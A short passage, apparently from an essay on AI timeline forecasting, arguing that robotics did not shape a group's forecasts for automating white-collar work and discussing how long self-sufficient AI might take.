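Robots do not appear to have influenced these forecasts. None of the methods in the table uses data on robots, and the group's next milestone, AI that can automate all white-collar work, excludes manual labor. Croxton's article also attributes the earlier dates to AI speeding up research. Even a complete failure of humanoid robots in October would have given these forecasters no reason to change their numbers. Lee could accept all of their dates and still expect self-sufficient AI to take fifty years. He would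 then have to explain why so many AI researchers, working for decades, would help the engineers building the robots so little.
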